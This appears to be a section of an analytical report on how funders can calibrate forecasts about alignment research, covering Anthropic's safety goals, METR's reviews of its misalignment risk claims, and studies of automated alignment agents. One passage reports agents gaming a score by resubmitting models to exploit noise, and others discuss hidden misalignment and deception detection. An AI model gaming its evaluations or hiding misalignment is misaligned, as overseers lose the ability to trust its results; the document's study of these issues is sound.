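Only one of the seven goals in the table was mainly about alignment. For that goal, Anthropic planned to check regularly that its training data and models were consistent with *Claude's constitution*, its statement of how its model Claude should behave. It also planned to use interpretability in those checks and to test its own arguments that the models were aligned. It had moderate confidence that it could keep the public constitution up to date and check the training data. It had high confidence in the parts of its model assessments that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did.

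The interpretability part seems to have gone well, since Anthropic says all its recent reports on new models include interpretability evidence. But it tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. That testing doesn't appear to depend on interpretability, so Anthropic may have been more confident about the testing, which fell short, than about the interpretability work, which succeeded. It had at least warned that its testing was still limited and that it would need to do more.

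Anthropic also ran the planned check on a sample of training data. The check found nothing that the company's other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. There may have been nothing more to find, or the check may have been unable to detect the problems that mattered, and a count of completed goals doesn't show which is true.

### When the forecaster keeps the score

Anthropic's success rate is 43% or 86%, depending on how we treat delays and revised dates. If we use the original dates and a day late counts as late, as it did for the clinical trials, Anthropic clearly achieved three of the seven goals in the table: the automated search, the data report and the verification prototype. If we accept revised dates and ignore delays of up to a week, it achieved six.

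Anthropic originally allowed 43 days for its study of extreme security and finished after 181. In May it moved the target date so it could put the same resources into other security work, which it thought would do more good. The project met the new date, but someone who had relied on the old one would have waited four and a half months longer than expected. Anthropic also decided not to focus on physical security, which the original plan had included.

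In the same May update, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it had become more optimistic and was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it hadn't yet done so.

It is reasonable to change a goal when circumstances change. Anthropic says that its goals may change and that it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. It also publishes the old versions, so outsiders can calculate the delays. It would be unfair to treat Anthropic's record as worse than that of a company that missed no dates because it published none.

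Still, Anthropic chose the goals, decided when to change them and judged whether it had met them. It might have left out goals it didn't expect to meet, which would make its published record look better than its safety work as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that these are "public goals" rather than commitments, and that when the company promises to make a good argument for safety, it also decides what counts as one. Anthropic could remove much of this problem by naming an outside judge when it sets a goal.

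### A developer's judgment and an outsider's

Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's broader claims. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behavior everywhere, and rated the expected harm from known misalignment as low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed as their best guess that the risk of a catastrophe was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk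 if there were one.

Anthropic and METR therefore agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much the evidence showed about alignment. The disagreement matters because if the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable, even if the alignment techniques keep working as well as they do now. A reader who saw only that an independent reviewer had agreed with the company could easily miss the disagreement.

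A developer usually knows more about its own models than outsiders do, so its more favorable judgment isn't necessarily biased. In this case, however, some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave the outsiders, Jurkovic and colleagues, the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. That right could have made the reviewers more polite, while their professional habit of looking for faults could have made them harsher. We don't know whether anyone on either side is an optimist by temperament.

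In November METR published another review, this time with access to much more private information. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risks of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

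In both cases METR was less reassured than Anthropic, though two reviews of one report by one organization are weak evidence about developers in general. We also have no outcome against which to score either disagreement. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both views, because METR and Anthropic both said the risk was low. In a fairer test, they would each predict something countable, such as how many serious failures a set of agreed tests will find in the next model, and record their predictions before anyone runs the tests.

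## How far to adjust a safety researcher's estimate

Nobody has scored enough forecasts about alignment techniques to know how far off a typical one is. A funder who wants to correct a researcher's estimate of 80% has to use evidence from other fields, the best of which comes from clinical trials. Premise 4 is that alignment work is similar enough to those fields for this to make sense.

### Alignment compared with clinical trials

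| | Clinical trials | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed endpoint | Investigators register a primary outcome in advance | Public tests exist for some failures but not for many others |
| Past cases | Thousands, in public registers | No register, and few forecasts with probabilities |
| Independent judges | Outsiders can compare results with the registered plan | Developers often judge their own work |
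| Feedback | Usually one result, after years | Hours on a standard test, perhaps never on the hardest questions |
| Target | The disease usually stays much the same | Companies keep replacing their models |
| Cost of a wrong yes | Patients take a useless or harmful drug | Anything from a bad product to a catastrophe |

The medical base rates are unusable because the endpoints, past cases and targets differ. A funder can't use the share of trials with a positive result to estimate how likely a deception-detection tool is to catch 95% of lies.

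Many alignment questions have no agreed endpoint. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes and intends. A company may also replace its model several times during a two-year project, and the newest one may be better at hiding its lies.

The error could still be in the same direction, especially for schedules. Alignment projects also have many steps that can run late, and researchers in both fields choose ideas that look good to them. A lack of independent judges makes an optimistic forecast harder to catch, though it doesn't make anyone's forecast more optimistic.

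How far to adjust an estimate may depend on how much feedback the researcher gets. Someone who tests a new training method every few hours should soon learn how often such methods fail, but a researcher forecasting how to control superhuman systems gets no such feedback and could stay too hopeful or too gloomy for years.

So premise 4 is only partly true. It gives a funder reason to suspect that an alignment project will finish late, and a weaker reason to suspect that the technique will work less well than its inventor expects, but no estimate of how large the delay or the shortfall will be.

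### Starting with similar cases

*Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster collects similar past projects, records how they turned out, and uses those results as the starting point. For example, if half of all comparable railways cost at least 40% more than planned, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 40% to the estimate. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tool will meet its standard by a certain date, the starting point is the base rate.

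Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method. It usually improved cost forecasts, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A broad class such as "all road projects" includes many cases that vary widely, while a narrow class includes only a few very similar ones, which makes their average less reliable.

The method also has drawbacks. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it reduced losses by screening out some bad dams, but it also screened out many more that would have been worth building. Some critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues argue that cost overruns often come from complexity and ordinary error, and that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Road planners in Iceland seemed to have little need for the method because their forecasts were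 already fairly accurate.

According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended the method in 2005 as an addition to traditional ones and called it beneficial for non-routine projects. Alignment research is highly non-routine, so the method should suit it, but for the same reason there are few past cases to use.

### Adjusting the 80%

Suppose that the funder finds a base rate of 30% for comparable deception tools and gives the researcher's 80% a weight of one quarter. The adjusted estimate is

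0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%

The choice of base rate matters a great deal:

| Base rate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |

If the researcher had said 60% instead of 80%, the estimate in the middle row would fall by only five points, to 37.5%. At this weight, the funder should worry more about which past tools belong in the comparison than about whether the researcher is an optimist.

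Even when everyone agrees on the reference class, a small one leaves the success rate very uncertain. If three of ten earlier tools succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The adjusted estimate could then be anywhere from 25% to 69%, so writing it as "42.5%" makes it look much more precise than it is.

### Choosing the weight

The right weight for a researcher's estimates depends on how much more often techniques succeed when the researcher gives them a higher chance. Suppose techniques that a researcher puts at 80% succeed 10 percentage points more often than those they put at 40%. The estimates differ by 40 points but the success rates differ by only 10, so the weight should be 10/40, or one quarter. If both groups succeed equally often, the estimates contain no information and the weight should be zero.

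This is why discrimination matters more than optimism. Ben, in the earlier example, gave 90% to every technique that worked and 70% to every one that didn't. Averaging his estimates with the 50% base rate at a weight of one quarter gives 60% and 55%, which loses nearly all the information in them. A 20-point difference in his estimates corresponded to a 100-point difference in results, so his weight should be 5.

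A weight that large makes sense only if the funder also corrects for Ben's habit of guessing high. With a track record, the funder can use

adjusted estimate = base rate + weight × (estimate − the forecaster's average estimate)

Ben's average estimate is 80%, so his 90% becomes 50% + 5 × 10%, or 100%, and his 70% becomes 0%. Both adjusted estimates are exactly right, although a real forecaster is unlikely to be so consistent.

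The 42.5% estimate is too high if the researcher is usually overoptimistic. Suppose the researcher who said 80% gives techniques 70% on average, and 30% of them work. The 80% is then only 10 points above this person's usual forecast, so by the same formula the adjusted estimate should be 30% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. The simple average was ten points higher because it kept a quarter of the researcher's usual 40-point excess.

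Hardly any alignment researcher has a long enough forecasting record to show how much weight their estimates deserve, so in practice the weight is a guess. Evidence from other fields can suggest when to raise or lower it. Clinical investigators were fairly good at judging which trials were more likely to have a positive result, but barely better than chance at judging which would finish on time. A researcher's estimate of when a technique will work therefore probably deserves less weight than their estimate of whether it will work.

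The reference class should also count for less as a project advances. In a study of Turkish public buildings that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, reference-class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design existed, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. Similarly, once other people have used a deception tool successfully on several models, a forecast for it should rely less on how similar tools have fared.

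### Why a flat discount is a mistake

Halving every estimate, on the assumption that all researchers are optimists, is simpler but makes the estimates of an overly pessimistic researcher less accurate. Suppose that 40% of techniques succeed and a researcher gives each of them a 20% chance. Halving that to 10% worsens the average Brier score from 0.28 to 0.33. Averaging it with the base rate, with a weight of one quarter on the researcher's estimate, gives 35% and improves the score to about 0.24.

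Adjusting an estimate toward the base rate can raise it if it is too low or lower it if it is too high, whereas a flat discount can only lower it. Being able to raise an estimate matters because the field may attract worried people, and a few projects, such as Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards, have finished early.

Discounting only the researchers who seem cheerful would be no better. The evidence that an optimistic temperament goes with optimistic estimates is weak, and a funder's impression from an informal conversation is probably a worse measure of temperament than a questionnaire.

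### Whether AI makes past delays misleading

One objection to using past cases is that people did the work in all of them, whereas AI now does a growing share. If AI makes alignment research ten times faster, old schedules might be of very little use for predicting new ones.

There is good evidence for a speedup on well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw one another's scores.

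The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

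The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it is inflated by the optimizer's curse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score. The study excluded these attempts.

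A more ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results are impressive, and a forecaster who ignored them would probably be too pessimistic about how quickly developers can fix a failure they can already measure. But the agents needed a score to improve, so they couldn't have worked on a failure that was new or too rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow.

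Automation could make readiness estimates worse where no reliable score exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a technique that had failed. This could happen even if the AI doing the research did not intend to deceive anyone.

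A speedup in some stages also shortens a whole project by less than one might expect. The deception tool had six stages of four months each. Suppose that AI makes it ten times faster to collect examples of lies, train the detector and test it, but not to get access to a suitable model, repeat the test on a stronger one or have another lab check the result. The project then takes

3 × 0.4 + 3 × 4 = 13.2 months

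instead of 24. That is a big improvement, but the project is less than twice as fast. A researcher who thinks only about the stages that AI has transformed could easily promise the tool in three months.

Because AI may speed up the research, past projects may be a poor guide to how long the work takes but still a reasonable guide to how far it runs over its plan. Researchers who already count on AI's help when they set a date could be late by the same proportion as before, though nobody knows yet whether they are. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get, so even a faster project could finish too late.

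### Asking people with no stake in the technique

A funder could also ask for estimates from independent researchers, who have less reason to be hopeful about someone else's tool. However, the observers in the student experiments were too pessimistic and no more accurate than the students.

Safety experts also disagree a lot, as Baig and colleagues found when they built a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers reading each one. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers who hadn't discussed a pair of proposals together preferred the same one. At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

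The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed 68% of the time. The final test kept only 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Agreement on those was about 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

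About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. The claim about carry-over in a readiness estimate is an expectation of this kind, and it is the claim a funder most needs help with. Another 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal and four more to discuss it, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* at LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

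These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The researchers judged how good the proposals were, but nobody carried out the projects to see who was right. Ten experts could all prefer a technique that fails. Still, if two experts disagree this often, relying on only one is risky.

Averaging several forecasts removes some of the noise. Suppose each forecaster's error has a part that everyone in the field shares, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a part of their own, with a standard deviation of 20. The typical error of an average of *n* forecasts is

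√(10² + 20²/*n*)

This is 22 points for one forecaster, 14 for four and still just over 10 for a hundred. Adding forecasters never removes optimism or pessimism they all share, so at least some should come from outside the field.

### What a funder learned from its own forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asked its staff to attach probabilities to what they expected from each grant, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been scored as true or false.

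The staff were well calibrated overall. The main exception was predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the usual benchmark of 0.25. Discrimination improved the score by only 0.037, out of a possible 0.25 or so. Prieto suggests discrimination was low because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, without researching each question.

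The funders' calibration suggests that people who want projects to succeed can still give sensible probabilities. But most of their predictions weren't about whether a scientific idea would work, and funders may be less attached to a project than the people doing it. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and may have read an ambiguous result generously. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and those may have turned out differently.

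A researcher's forecasting record takes a long time to build. When the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, only 198 had results. An alignment funder starting today would wait years before it could sensibly weight each researcher's estimates.

### Predictions before experiments, and markets

Researchers could build a record faster by writing down a probability before every experiment. This takes almost no time, and it stops people from later believing they had expected the result all along. In the study of automated researchers, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system locked the paper before the agent saw any score. If each paper had also included the chance that the method would beat the current leader, the study would have produced about 1,600 forecasts.

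Forecasts like these would show whether someone is too hopeful about next week's test, but not whether they are too hopeful about a model that arrives in two years. Labs would therefore also need to record some predictions about how well techniques carry over to new models, such as how a detector will do on the next model a company releases, and ask someone else to run the test.

In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if, say, a second lab repeats a published result. A price of 42 cents suggests that they put the chance at about 42%. Psychologists and economists have run such markets on whether findings in their fields will replicate. A skeptic who won't criticize a senior colleague in public can bet against the colleague's technique instead.

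Prediction markets would suit the claim that a technique works in its authors' own test, because another lab can repeat the test within months. They would be much less useful for predicting whether a technique will control a superhuman system. Traders would have to tie up their money for years, the judge might be unable to tell a safe system from a deceptive one, and few people would be alive to collect if the outcome were catastrophic. A small market also gives an advantage to anyone who has already seen the result.

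### The case for staying optimistic

*The Research Optimist's Defense* (Benjamin and Kimmelman, 2016) considers five defenses of unrealistic optimism in clinical research, and argues that each has some force but none removes the moral concern about a research community that is too optimistic as a whole. The defenses are that nobody would attempt anything difficult unless researchers were too hopeful, that nobody can objectively assess optimism, that researchers' probabilities are hard to interpret because they aren't used to giving them, that oversight cancels out any harm, and that nothing can be done about the optimism.

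The claim that nobody can objectively assess optimism is more convincing for alignment than for medicine, because success in alignment often has no agreed definition. Alignment developers also often judge their own work, which makes the appeal to oversight weaker than it is in medicine.

Psychologists have tested whether optimism improves performance. In one experiment, they randomly told people they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the answers right on a test of guessing strangers' ages. The encouraged group expected to do better (66% against 44%) but scored only 43% against 39%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a math test, the scores were 45% and 44%. Other people asked to predict these results expected gaps of 12 to 14 points.

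In a third task, participants looked for the cartoon character Waldo in 12 crowded pictures. Those the experimenters had made optimistic searched for longer, 15.0 minutes on average compared with 12.4, but found him only slightly more often (5.6 times compared with 5.3, again possibly by chance). Participants with more optimistic temperaments, as measured by the LOT-R, also tended to search for longer, with a correlation of 0.18, but didn't clearly find Waldo more often.

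Optimism therefore seems to make people more persistent, at least for a few minutes. Persistence may help more in research than in a picture puzzle, since a technique can fail for two years and then work. But some techniques never work, and an optimist may be slower to try something else. The experiments were too short to show which happens more often.

People seem to understand that optimism suits some situations better than others. When 80 people read about someone who needed motivation to work hard, they recommended that the person overestimate their chance of success by about eight points. When the same person had important decisions to make, the readers recommended an overestimate of only about two points, which wasn't clearly different from recommending accuracy.

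A safety researcher needs motivation, but that doesn't have to conflict with giving a company the accurate probability it needs to decide whether to deploy a model. A researcher can be determined to make the deception tool succeed and still estimate a 40% chance that it will, just as a surgeon can try everything to save a patient who will probably die. If that proves too hard, someone else on the team can make the estimate.

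The company also has to decide how high a probability is high enough. If relying on a technique that works brings a benefit *B*, and relying on one that fails costs *C*, deployment is worthwhile only when the chance that it works is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a failure would do as much harm as a success would do good, the threshold is 50%. The researcher's 80% would then justify deployment and the adjusted 42.5% wouldn't, so the adjustment changes the decision. If a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, the threshold is 90% and neither estimate reaches it.

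This threshold should account for the danger of wrongly approving a technique. If an adviser thinks the chance that a technique works is 42.5% but reports 20% "to be safe," the company counts that danger twice and may reject a technique that would have made its model safer.
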